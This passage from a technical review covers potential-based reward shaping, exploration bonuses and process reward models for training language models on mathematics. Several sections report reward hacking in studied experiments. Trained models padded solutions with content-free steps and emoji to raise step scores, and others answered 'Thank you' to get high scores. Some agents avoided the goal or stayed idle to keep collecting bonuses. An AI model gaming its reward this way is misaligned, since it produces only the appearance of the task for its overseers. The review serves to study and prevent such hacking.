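This requires an off-policy algorithm, one that can learn about a policy from actions that another policy chose. Q-learning can do this, but PPO and GRPO learn from recent attempts by the policy being trained, so they can't use the method without modification.

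Cipollone and colleagues also tried maps with errors. One showed a nonexistent direct route to the goal, and another added a second false connection. The errors slowed learning, but the agents still reached the desired policy, and even the worse map was more useful than none.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as training goes on, for example by training a model to estimate progress. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the potential can depend on time as well as on the state, as Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) recount in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*. The shaping reward becomes

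F = γΦ(next state, next time) − Φ(current state, current time).

When the agent leaves a state, it must lose the same amount of potential that it gained on entering. Suppose a learned potential gives a program 0.5 when the agent writes it, and an update raises this to 0.7 before the next edit. If the training code subtracts 0.7, the agent loses 0.2 more than it gained. Subtracting the stored value of 0.5 avoids this.

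The final potential must still be 0. Shaping with a changing potential is no longer equivalent to using different initial value estimates, so the previous section's explanation of how shaping helps doesn't fully apply.

### Bonuses that depend on history or actions

In tasks with rare rewards, researchers often give an agent a bonus for exploring. The bonus is typically large the first time the agent visits a state and shrinks with each visit. It depends on what the agent has already done, so a potential defined only on the environment's states can't produce it.

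Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, make these bonuses safe by taking them back. The agent receives each bonus as usual until the last step, when it receives

−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + Fₙ₋₂/γ), where n = N,

instead of a bonus. Dividing by powers of γ makes up for the delay, so the bonuses and the repayment have a discounted total of 0.

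This is safe because the agent's choice at any step t cannot change the net bonus it receives from then on. Later deductions cancel the bonuses from step t onward, and the deductions still to come for earlier bonuses are already fixed. The argument fails if a bonus depends on later actions, as some bonuses for keeping options open do.

Most exploration bonuses are positive, so the agent collects many small rewards and then one large penalty. For a while, it may learn that states late in an attempt are bad, even though the goal is often among them. Forbes and colleagues reduce this effect by subtracting a running average from each bonus.

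They tested both versions with PPO on an 8-by-8 grid where the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The bonus was a constant α divided by the number of visits to the current state. The table gives the number of training steps before the agent reliably reached the goal:

| Added reward | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 million | did not learn | did not learn |
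| Plain bonus | 1.46 million | 2.88 million | 6.07 million |
| Bonus repaid at the end | 2.29 million | did not learn | did not learn |
| The same, minus the average bonus | 1.67 million | 1.67 million | 1.26 million |

In the last setting, the agent trained with the plain bonus took an average of 62 steps to finish, because the bonus had taught it to take detours. The agent trained with repayment and the average subtracted took 51. In the first setting, however, the agent learned faster with the plain bonus. Forbes and colleagues suggest that in easy tasks an agent may learn about the repayment before it has solved the task, and then ignore the bonus too soon. The figures seem to come from one training run per setting, so they don't show how much results vary between runs.

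Bonuses can be taken back before the episode ends. In their later work, Forbes and colleagues prove that any schedule is safe if it takes back each bonus exactly once, with the right discounting, and never before the agent receives it. Taking a bonus back in the same step cancels it completely, so a designer has to choose a delay long enough for the bonus to influence learning.

A potential that depends on the action as well as the state needs a different correction. For example, a designer might give Φ(s, a) a higher value for edits to the function named in an error message. Shaping then changes the action values to Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), and because Φ differs between actions, this can change which action has the highest value. Wiewiora and colleagues solved this in 2003 by adding Φ(s, a) back whenever the agent chooses an action. A 2015 method converted any reward on actions into a potential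 that changes over time, but Behboudian and colleagues later proved that the method can alter the best policy.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADOPS, a method that lets a bonus change how much better one action is than another, but not which action is best. ADOPS keeps separate estimates of the task's reward and the bonus. Suppose the current policy takes an action worth 0.3 in the task, with no bonus, and another action is worth 0.2 with a bonus of 0.5. The bonus would make the second action look better, so ADOPS cuts it to just under 0.1, which keeps that action slightly worse. It would leave a bonus of 0.05 unchanged.

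Potential-based shaping can't do this, because it makes the total bonus independent of the agent's choices. But ADOPS relies on accurate value estimates, which an agent doesn't have early in training. The proof also assumes that training never settles on a policy that changing a single action would clearly improve.

### Fading the bonus out

Another option is to multiply the bonus by a coefficient that falls to 0 before training ends, as Behboudian and colleagues do in a method called PIES. The agent receives only the task's reward in the last phase of training, so any bonus is allowed, even one that doesn't come from a potential.

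But the agent must find the goal while it still has the bonus, and then have enough time to unlearn any bad habits. Li and colleagues applied the same idea abruptly when they switched from the pass rate to the binary reward.

Forbes and colleagues compared fading, repayment and ADOPS on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which an agent has to explore for a long time before it scores. All the methods started from the same exploration bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching screens that a second network can't yet predict well.

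The agents never scored a point when all their bonuses were subtracted at the end of the episode. Each version was run only once, but the formula explains the failure. With γ = 0.99, taking back a bonus 1,000 steps later means subtracting about 23,000 times its size. An ordinary potential doesn't have this problem, because the agent never loses more than its current potential. With γ = 1, the amount subtracted is the sum of the bonuses.

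Repaying each bonus one step later worked better, but over ten runs of each version, those agents still scored below agents trained with the plain bonus. With fading, the agents did well at first, but their scores fell rapidly as the bonus approached 0 halfway through training, and never recovered.

Only one method, which began with the plain bonus and gradually phased in the ADOPS correction, scored significantly higher than the plain bonus alone. Over 20 runs of each, a difference this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. This is modest evidence, because Forbes and colleagues tried three versions of ADOPS. All three did clearly better than fading.

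### Potentials based on the whole of training

Policy invariance applies only to optimal policies, so an agent can still behave badly, or never find the goal, if training stops early or gets stuck.

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) extends the theory to cover the learning process. In a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP, the agent doesn't know which task it faces. The state therefore includes everything the agent has observed so far, and a learning algorithm counts as a policy. The best algorithm collects the most reward while it learns, averaged over a range of possible tasks.

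Lidayan and colleagues define a potential φ(h) on the history h and prove that the shaping reward

F = γφ(new history) − φ(old history)

never changes which learning algorithms are best. They also prove the converse, that no other form of bonus is safe in every such problem. These results matter most for meta-learning, in which an outer training process searches for a good learning algorithm. They don't say that an existing algorithm such as PPO will learn well with the bonus.

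Lidayan and colleagues compared a potential with a direct bonus in a small experiment. They used meta-learning to train an agent's strategy over many games. In each game, the agent had ten pulls on two levers, one giving a reward 10% of the time and the other 90%, without knowing which was which. When the potential was the number of pulls on whichever lever gave a reward first, the agent learned the best strategy sooner. When they gave the same number directly as a bonus, the agent learned to stay with that lever, even if it was the bad one.

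A second theorem covers ordinary reinforcement learning. The potential must have an upper limit and never fall during training, like the number of different levers, out of 100, that an agent has tried. The shaping rewards in an attempt cancel except for the potential at the end, so a policy can gain from shaping only by raising the potential. Each increase leaves less room below the limit, and eventually less than any chosen amount ε remains. From then on, a policy that maximises the shaped return is within ε of the best policy for the task. The theorem puts no limit on how long this takes and doesn't guarantee that the agent will find such a policy.

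This kind of potential doesn't go back to 0 after each attempt. Lidayan and colleagues argue that it shouldn't, because what an agent has learned keeps its value when an attempt ends.

They tested the idea on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car has to climb out of a valley. The car can't drive straight up to the goal, so it first has to back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. Each step costs 1, and an attempt lasts at most 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues trained agents with PPO, using ten runs for each of these rewards:

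| Added reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Distance from the bottom of the valley, paid at every step | The car went further early on, then learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus |
| Potential equal to the current distance | No reward hacking, but no faster learning |
| Potential equal to a smoothed record of the greatest distance so far in training | Reached the goal sooner, with no reward hacking |

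The second reward may not have helped because the car has to roll back to build momentum, and it loses potential each time. The record never falls, so rolling back brings no extra penalty under the reward based on it. That reward resembles the one-time bonuses that misled the coding agent, except that the agent could earn those again in every attempt. An agent can raise a record only a limited number of times across all of training, so the reward's influence fades.

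### Shifting and scaling a potential

Two potentials that rank every state the same way can produce very different learning speeds. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain this by looking at the first update in Q-learning. Let r be the task's reward for an ordinary step, and suppose every value estimate starts at Q₀. The agent raises its estimate for an action only if r + F + γQ₀ is greater than Q₀, or

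r + F > (1 − γ)Q₀.

If each step gives a reward of −1 and Q₀ is 0, a useful move looks good only if its shaping reward is above 1. This never happens when the potential is between 0 and 1.

Such a mismatch can hinder learning even when the potential is perfect. On a 25-by-25 grid, Müller and Kudenko set the potential of each state to its true value under the best policy. The agent learned quickly when the estimates started at 0, but it hadn't learned after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1.

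Initial estimates are hard to control in a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko change the potential instead. They add b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state that doesn't end the attempt, which adds

γb/(γ − 1) − b/(γ − 1) = b

to the shaping reward for every ordinary step. Setting b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r removes the mismatch. With a cost of 1 per step and Q₀ = 0, b is 1.

Because the final potential has to stay at 0, this shift adds b/(1 − γ) to the reward for ending an attempt, which is 20 when b = 1 and γ = 0.95. The best policy doesn't change, because receiving 1 per step forever adds the same discounted amount. But until the agent learns that continuing adds as much, the large reward favors stopping.

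Müller and Kudenko tested the shift on a grid with five runs per setting, using a potential based on distance to the goal. When the only task reward was 1 at the goal, the agent learned within 250,000 steps only with the calculated value of b. When each step cost 1, the agent learned very quickly in some runs with that value and not at all in others. In the failed runs, the agent kept returning to a place where the time limit had once ended an attempt, because it had received a large reward there.

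In Cart Pole, an agent earns 1 for every step that it keeps a pole balanced on a cart. Müller and Kudenko used the pole's angle as the potential and ran each setting ten times. With b at or below 0, agents learned faster than without shaping. With b above 0, they barely kept the pole up, probably because at γ = 0.99 a shift of 1 adds 100 to the reward for ending an attempt, and dropping the pole ends it. Balancing the pole was still the best policy, as the theorem guarantees, but the agents didn't learn it.

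In Mountain Car, the potential was the car's speed. Of the values of b tested, only 0 and 1 produced agents that reliably reached the goal, and b = 1 gave the best results, as the formula predicts for a penalty of 1 per step.

Scaling the potential can't replace the shift. If the goal is worth 1 and Q₀ is 0, the potential has to stay below 1. Otherwise, subtracting it when the agent reaches the goal will cancel the reward, and the agent's first success will look like a loss.

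Discounting can also give a small improvement the wrong sign. Suppose the coding agent has 1,000 tests, γ is 0.99, and an edit raises the number of passing tests from 700 to 701. The shaping reward is

0.99 × 0.701 − 0.7 = −0.006.

The agent loses reward for a useful edit when the edit raises Φ by less than Φ(s) × (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.007 here. Müller and Kudenko propose a potential that grows exponentially with progress, so that the smallest gain in progress that gets a positive reward is the same at every level. With γ = 1, any improvement gets a positive reward.

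### Potentials from a vision-language model

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) describes a way to learn the potential instead of writing it by hand. A vision language model receives two pictures of a simulated robot and a description of the goal, such as opening a drawer, and picks the picture that is closer to the goal. A second network learns to predict these preferences, and its output becomes the potential. Müller and Kudenko keep the potential between 0 and 0.9, below the goal reward of 1, and set it to 0 at the end of an episode. They retrain the network repeatedly and then recalculate the shaping rewards for all stored experience, so both terms of each reward use the same version of the potential.

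They tested seven tasks, with five runs for each method. They measured the labels' accuracy by comparing the model's choices with the true distances from the gripper to the object and from the object to its target. Always choosing the first picture would be right 49.5% of the time.

| Task | Label accuracy | Learning compared with the sparse reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 75.3% | faster |
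| Top burner | 70.2% | faster |
| Light switch | 60.4% | faster |
| Press a button | 59.4% | faster |
| Open a window | 54.7% | faster |
| Open a door | 48.5% | slightly better |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | slightly better |

In the button task, agents learned faster than with a dense reward that people had designed using information hidden from the agent.

Müller and Kudenko also added the learned score directly to the task's reward, without turning it into a potential. This helped about as much as potential-based shaping in the microwave and window tasks, but interfered with learning in the button, burner and light-switch tasks. Potential-based shaping therefore seems to make training less sensitive to the model's mistakes.

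To test how much label accuracy matters, they replaced the model in the door task with a program that gave correct labels at a fixed rate, and ran each version 20 times. Agents generally learned faster with more accurate labels, and the benefit was clear at 60% accuracy and above. When most labels were wrong, agents tended to do worse early in training than with the sparse reward, because the potential led them away from the goal.

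These agents later overtook the ones trained on the sparse reward, even when every label was wrong. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the shaping made the agents explore more. Some of the gains in the seven tasks may therefore come from extra exploration rather than accurate labels from the vision-language model, particularly in the door and drawer tasks, where its labels were no better than chance.

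## Step-by-step scores for language-model reasoning

A process reward model can judge a language model's progress on a mathematics problem, much as the vision-language model did for robots. It reads the problem and the solution so far, then scores the latest step. Researchers successfully use these scores to pick the best of many finished solutions. The scores cause more trouble as training rewards, because the model being trained also decides how many steps to write.

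### What a step score measures

A process reward model learns from solutions with a label on each step. People can supply the labels, as they did for PRM800K, the dataset Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used to train their model in *Stop Summation*. A cheaper method is to have a language model finish the solution from each step. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) sampled eight continuations after each step and labelled the step correct if at least one reached the right answer.

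This test is lenient. If each continuation succeeds 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. A step that adds nothing should often pass too, because it doesn't make a promising solution much harder to finish.

Let r₁, r₂, …, r_K be the scores of a solution's K steps, each between 0 and 1. The simplest reward adds them up:

return = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K + success reward.

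Gao and colleagues set the success reward to 5. If an empty step scores 0.2, then 25 empty steps give the same total reward as a correct answer.

### Training on the sum

Gao and colleagues used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and tested it on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The table gives accuracy when the model always picks the most probable next token and when it samples. The next parts of this section explain the two repairs, Clip and Delta.

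| Reward in training | Most probable token | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Success reward alone | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Success + learned score for the whole solution | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| Success + raw step scores | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Success + step scores with Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Success + step scores with Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Success + step scores with Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

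The raw step-score figures come from the end of the first pass through the data, while the other trained models had five passes. Accuracy with raw step scores fell badly after the first pass. Normalising the scores only delayed the collapse, with accuracy at 29.66% after two passes and 12.36% after five.

For example, when asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, the trained model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which contained no mathematics but scored above 0.9. It then added steps consisting of an emoji or a single word, such as "ready", which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The return reached 146.42, which required at least 147 steps because no step can score more than 1.

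Cheng and colleagues saw the same kind of failure with a different process reward model and RLOO. When they summed the scores, their 7-billion-parameter model collapsed after 25 training steps. By step 80, its average on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. In one solution, the process reward model gave high scores to planning and low scores to the incorrect calculations that followed. Training on the sum made the model plan more and calculate less, until it planned without solving anything.

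A small penalty for each step does not reliably stop padding from raising a solution's reward. Gao and colleagues tested such a penalty by adding filler and repetition to an existing solution, and the padded versions could still score higher than the original. Dividing each score by the number of steps also failed in some cases.

### Limiting what extra steps can earn

Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with 0:

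reward for step k = min(r_k − η, 0).

Most steps then earn nothing and bad steps lose something, so a model can't gain by adding steps.

Cheng and colleagues instead credit each step with the lowest score among that step and the later ones, and give no credit to steps after the worst one. Adding another good step therefore can't raise the minimum. In practice, they approximate this by giving low scores much more weight in the sum. Training stayed stable for over 200 training steps, and the model averaged 49.3% with step scores alone, compared with 48.3% with a verifier alone.

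The process reward model was still exploitable. At around training step 270, the model being trained began giving answers such as "Thank you" or no answer at all. A process reward model reads from left to right, so it can give a harmless opening a high score even if no solution follows.

Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this and raised the average to 53.3%. Almost all of the five-point lead over the verifier alone comes from the AMC 2023 benchmark, where the score was 82.5%, compared with the verifier's 60.0%.

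### Why Delta is not potential-based shaping

Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score:

reward for step k = r_k − r_{k+1}, for k up to K − 2.

The second-to-last step earns its whole score, and the last step earns only the success reward. PPO credits a step with the rewards from that step onward. When these are added up, the later scores cancel, leaving

Delta: r_k + success reward

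for every step except the last.

Potential-based shaping with the same scores as potentials, and no discounting, subtracts in the other direction. Its reward for step k is r_k − r_{k−1}, with a potential of 0 for the bare problem and for the finished solution. Adding up from step k onward now leaves

potential-based shaping: −r_{k−1} + success reward.

Here are both calculations for a solution with four steps, leaving out the success reward:

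| Step | Score | Delta reward | Delta total from here on | Potential-based reward | Potential-based total from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Under potential-based shaping, the total from step 2 onward is −0.9 whatever the model writes in step 2, so the score of step 2 can't affect what the model chooses to write there. It can under Delta, because the score stays in the total.

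Suppose the model can continue with a step that scores 0.9 and leads to a correct answer 50% of the time, or with one that scores 0.2 and leads to a correct answer 60% of the time. With a success reward of 5, Delta gives the first an average of 0.9 + 2.5 = 3.4 and the second 0.2 + 3 = 3.2, so it favours the higher-scoring step even though that step succeeds less often. Potential-based shaping subtracts the same number from both average success rewards, 2.5 and 3, so it favours the second step.

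Delta does stop a model from earning more by padding its solution, because the step rewards add up to r₁ however many steps follow. The distortion arises because Delta deducts each step's score, r_k, from the reward for step k − 1, so the deduction no longer counts against step k when the model chooses it.

In the experiment, Delta alone did not meaningfully outperform the success reward. Gao and colleagues also tested six models with Clip and Delta together instead of the success reward alone. Accuracy on MATH changed by between −0.42 and +0.86 points when the models output the most probable token at each step, and rose by 0.41 to 1.84 points when they sampled tokens. The repairs therefore prevented the collapse, but the step scores added little to accuracy.

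### Subtracting the mean step score

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, propose two repairs that do preserve the best policy. The simpler one subtracts a solution's mean step score from each of its scores:

reward for step k = r_k − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K)/K.

For the four-step solution above, the mean is 0.75 and the rewards are 0.15, −0.15, 0.05 and −0.05. These add up to 0, as would the rewards for a solution with a hundred empty steps, so without discounting, only success affects the total.

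This guarantee is about the total for the whole solution. Suppose step scores are 1 or −1, success is worth 1, and the model has written two steps that each scored 1. It can finish with a step that scores −1 and gives the right answer, or one that scores 1 and gives a wrong answer:

| Last step | Reward for each of the first two steps | Reward for the last step, including success | Whole solution |
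|---|---|---|---|
| Scores −1, right answer | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1 |
| Scores 1, wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The right answer has the higher total reward, but the wrong one has the higher reward from the last step onward. A training method that credits each step only with the rewards from that step onward could therefore reinforce the wrong answer. The last step changes the mean, which also changes the rewards for earlier steps. Potential-based shaping avoids this because its reward for each step depends only on the solution just before and just after that step.

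### Adjusting step scores by the verdict

The second repair adapts ADOPS, the action-dependent method described in the previous section. ADOPS originally needed a network to estimate values, but the adapted version compares finished solutions instead. This is possible because the text so far and the next step determine the new state.

Let U be the highest total of step scores that the agent has obtained from the current point, or 0 if that total is negative. Success is again worth 1. The method then adjusts the scores from that point onward:

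- if the answer is right, it raises their total to U if it was lower
- if the answer is wrong, it cuts their total to just below 1 + U if it was higher.

A right answer then earns at least 1 + U, including the success reward, and a wrong answer earns less. If U is 6, a right answer with a step total of 2 rises from 3 to 7, while a wrong answer with a step total of 6 stays at 6. The methods that rank attempts within verifier classes also put every success above every failure.

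ADOPS also leaves harmless bonuses unchanged. In earlier work, Forbes and colleagues give the example of a bonus that repeats the task's own reward. Methods that take back every bonus would cancel this one.

### Re-scoring recorded answers

Forbes and colleagues applied each method to the VersaPRM dataset to see whether step scores reward wrong answers in practice. The dataset contains about 84,000 recorded answers to 5,750 questions, with each line of reasoning labeled 1 or −1. The researchers added each answer's step rewards to its success reward and found the highest positive total for each question. A false positive is a wrong answer that reaches this total, and a false negative is a correct answer that falls short of it.

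| Reward | False positives | False negatives | Correct, highest total | Wrong, lower total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original step scores | 3.2% | 44.8% | 7.4% | 44.6% |
| Delta | 13.5% | 0.6% | 51.6% | 34.2% |
| Mean subtraction | 0% | 0% | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| ADOPS | 0% | 0% | 52.2% | 47.8% |

The 44.8% figure makes the original scores look worse than they are. Each question has about 15 answers, and usually only one or two can have the highest total, so a correct answer counts as a false negative even if the answer above it is also correct. The 30% error rate among answers with the highest total (3.2 out of 10.6) is more informative.

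Delta's 13.5% also needs careful interpretation. With these labels, Delta adds only the first step's label to the total, so a wrong answer can normally outscore a correct one only if the correct answer began with a bad step. The low rate of false negatives suggests this was uncommon. Many of the false positives probably come from questions with no correct answer on record, where Delta still gives higher scores to wrong answers that begin well.

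The zeros for the two new methods follow from their formulas. Forbes and colleagues re-scored stored answers without training a model, so their analysis shows which answers each reward favours but not whether any of the methods helps a model learn.

### One total per answer leaves no partial credit

When the step rewards in every solution add up to 0, all failed attempts have the same total, as under potential-based shaping with a final potential of 0. An algorithm that uses only one total per solution then gets no information beyond the verdict, so the step scores can help only by changing the credit that individual steps receive.

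Some methods score each step but then combine the scores into one number. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes a 2025 algorithm that mixes the average step score with the verdict and assigns the result as the reward at the last token. Averaging limits the gain from padding, but a good step and the mistake that follows it still receive the same credit.

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a learned score for the reasoning as a potential and claims that this doesn't change the best policy. The bare question has a potential of 0, so the changes in potential add up to the score of the finished response. The method therefore needs to score only the finished response, and in effect it adds that score to the verdict. But the best policy is guaranteed to stay the same only if the final potential is 0, which would remove the added score.

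An alternative is to credit each step only with its own change in potential, leaving out all later changes. Let V be the chance that the current policy reaches the right answer from a given point. With a success reward of 1 and no discounting, set

credit for a step = V after the step − V before it.

This change in V is the step's advantage, as defined in the opening section, so training on it raises the success rate without adding a new goal. Suppose V starts at 0.5, rises to 0.75 after the first step and falls to 0 after the second. The first step gets a credit of 0.25 even though the final answer is wrong, and the second gets −0.75. Standard GRPO would give both steps the same credit.

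This works only if V is accurate. If V is wrong, later changes don't cancel the error, so the guarantee of potential-based shaping doesn't apply. Estimating V accurately can also take a lot of computation.

### The cost of estimating success

The most thorough test of this idea, *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found that it wasn't worth the extra computation. The researchers cut each solution at five points and sampled four continuations from each point. They used the share of continuations that reached the right answer as the estimate of V, and credited each segment with the change in this estimate. The main tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the harder MATH problems, and they fixed the main comparisons in advance.

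After the same number of updates, the model trained with these credits was 1.5 points more accurate than one trained with standard GRPO. But the continuations made up 91% of the text generated in training. With the same number of tokens, standard GRPO made 584 updates instead of 50, and its model was 14.3 points more accurate over five pairs of runs.

Tokens overstate the cost somewhat, because generating continuations is faster than training on them. Twelve further pairs of runs compared the methods by tokens and by training time. The table gives the difference from standard GRPO in percentage points:

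| Continuations from each cut | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| 2 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 1 | −6.8 | −2.2 |

Singh and colleagues also tried a learned estimate of V, which needs no continuations, and credited each segment with the change in this estimate. With equal tokens, this method was 0.4 points less accurate than standard GRPO, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With equal training time, it was 1.2 points less accurate. In another study with longer solutions, they compared four kinds of step credit with standard GRPO at equal training time. All four did worse, the best two by 1.1 points.

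In a separate set of runs, a large weight on the step credit lowered accuracy by 12.4 points even with equal updates. The credits still pointed almost exactly in the direction independently estimated to raise accuracy. A reward can therefore pass a check on individual updates and still lower accuracy over a whole training run.

These experiments used small models and short solutions to problems that the models could often solve. Partial credit should matter more when success is rare, but sampled continuations then measure progress poorly. If each continuation succeeds 1% of the time, only about 18% of solutions will have a success among their 20 continuations. For the other 82%, the estimate of V is 0 at every cut.

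### A cheaper estimate

*SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) estimates progress by making the model answer from partway through a solution. It divides the solution into eight segments, usually cutting where the model is unsure of the next word. At each cut, the model tries several times to give the final answer within about 16 tokens. The share of correct answers is the potential Φ. Training with eight segments instead of one took only 1.17 times as much computation.

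Each segment's credit is

verdict + 0.3 × (γΦ(after) − Φ(before)),

where γ falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer. A long segment that makes no progress therefore loses credit, especially if the model was already close to the answer. For example, if Φ stays at 0.8 and γ is 0.9, the shaping part in brackets is −0.08. Ai and colleagues deliberately give up policy invariance here, because they want the model to prefer shorter solutions.

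The method improved average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for all three models:

| Starting model | GRPO | SHAPE | Change in solution length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1% | 54.7% | −31.8% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6% | 59.4% | −30.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% | 77.5% | −23.3% |

Most of the accuracy gain may not depend on the length rule. With γ fixed at 0.9, the first model scored 36.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 37.1% for the full method and 34.7% for GRPO. This is only weak evidence because AIME 2024 is a small benchmark.

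Ai and colleagues also compared their method with an earlier method, MRT, which gives each segment a bonus proportional to the verdict minus the potential at that point. This rewards a model for getting into difficulty. If a successful solution passes through potentials of 0.5 and 0.5, the two differences add up to 1, but if it passes through 0.5 and 0.1, they add up to 1.4. Using the change in potential removes this incentive, because a segment that lowers the potential loses credit. Late in training, the model trained with MRT took more steps that lowered its potential, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove the bonus caused them.

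### Keeping the credit when an attempt fails

A program can sometimes measure progress directly, without continuations or a learned scorer. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *Tev*, built 1,170 computer tasks by starting from a complete, correct result and corrupting the input files. Because they know the correct result for each stage, a program can score the agent's files after every turn. The potential rises as the agent completes stages and falls if it damages earlier work.

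They reward each change in potential, with a weight of 0.25, but don't set the potential to 0 at the end. An attempt's total is therefore

1 if it passes, otherwise 0, + 0.25 × final potential.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this changes the objective, but they accept it because failed attempts then have different totals, so a group with no successes can still produce an update. A failed attempt earns at most 0.25, and a successful one earns 1.25. A policy change that raises this reward could still lower the success rate, but by less than 20 percentage points, according to the earlier bound on capped partial credit.

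They tested the reward by training a 9-billion-parameter model on part of the collection. The evaluation used 18 separate tasks, with five attempts at each:

| Reward | Average score | Tasks solved at least once | GPU-hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 6% | none |
| Pass/fail only | 0.25 | 6% | 16.7 |
| Pass/fail + change in potential | 0.29 | 11% | 9.0 |
| Pass/fail + potential itself, every turn | 0.29 | 6% | 9.7 |

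The step reward reduced the computation needed for each update, the opposite of what Singh and colleagues found. Scoring the files takes little computation, and training discards fewer groups in which every attempt failed. The accuracy results are less certain, because 11% is two tasks and 6% is one. Using the potential itself as the reward at every turn gave the same average score, but more attempts ran out of space before the agent submitted anything.

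*World Potential Model* (2026) makes a similar choice. It sets the final potential to 1 after a success and keeps the last estimate after a failure. *VeriGate* (2026) uses a process reward model only when the verifier gives a group no learning signal. When the step scores replaced the verifier's verdict altogether, the language model learned to write well-structured solutions that scored highly but reached wrong answers.

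### Small step rewards under GRPO

A step reward can dominate training even when its total is capped at a small value. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Before each action, the agent predicted what it would observe next. A program scored the prediction between 0 and 1, and the agent received 0.1 times the change in this score. These rewards could add at most 0.1 to an attempt's total, while success added 10.

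With GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, every ALFWorld run that kept this reward collapsed. The agents learned to predict their observations almost perfectly but almost never completed a task. An agent can make accurate predictions by staying where nothing changes. The original theorem doesn't cover this potential because it depends on the agent's predictions as well as the state of the task.

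Reducing the weight on the prediction rewards from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 didn't prevent the collapse. Wang's version of GRPO compared the rewards of all the individual steps in a group, up to about 200 of them. When every attempt failed, most of the variation between steps came from the prediction rewards, so their size cancelled out, as it does for other partial credit under GRPO.

Removing only the division by the standard deviation did prevent it. The agents then performed about as well as those trained without the prediction reward, but no better.
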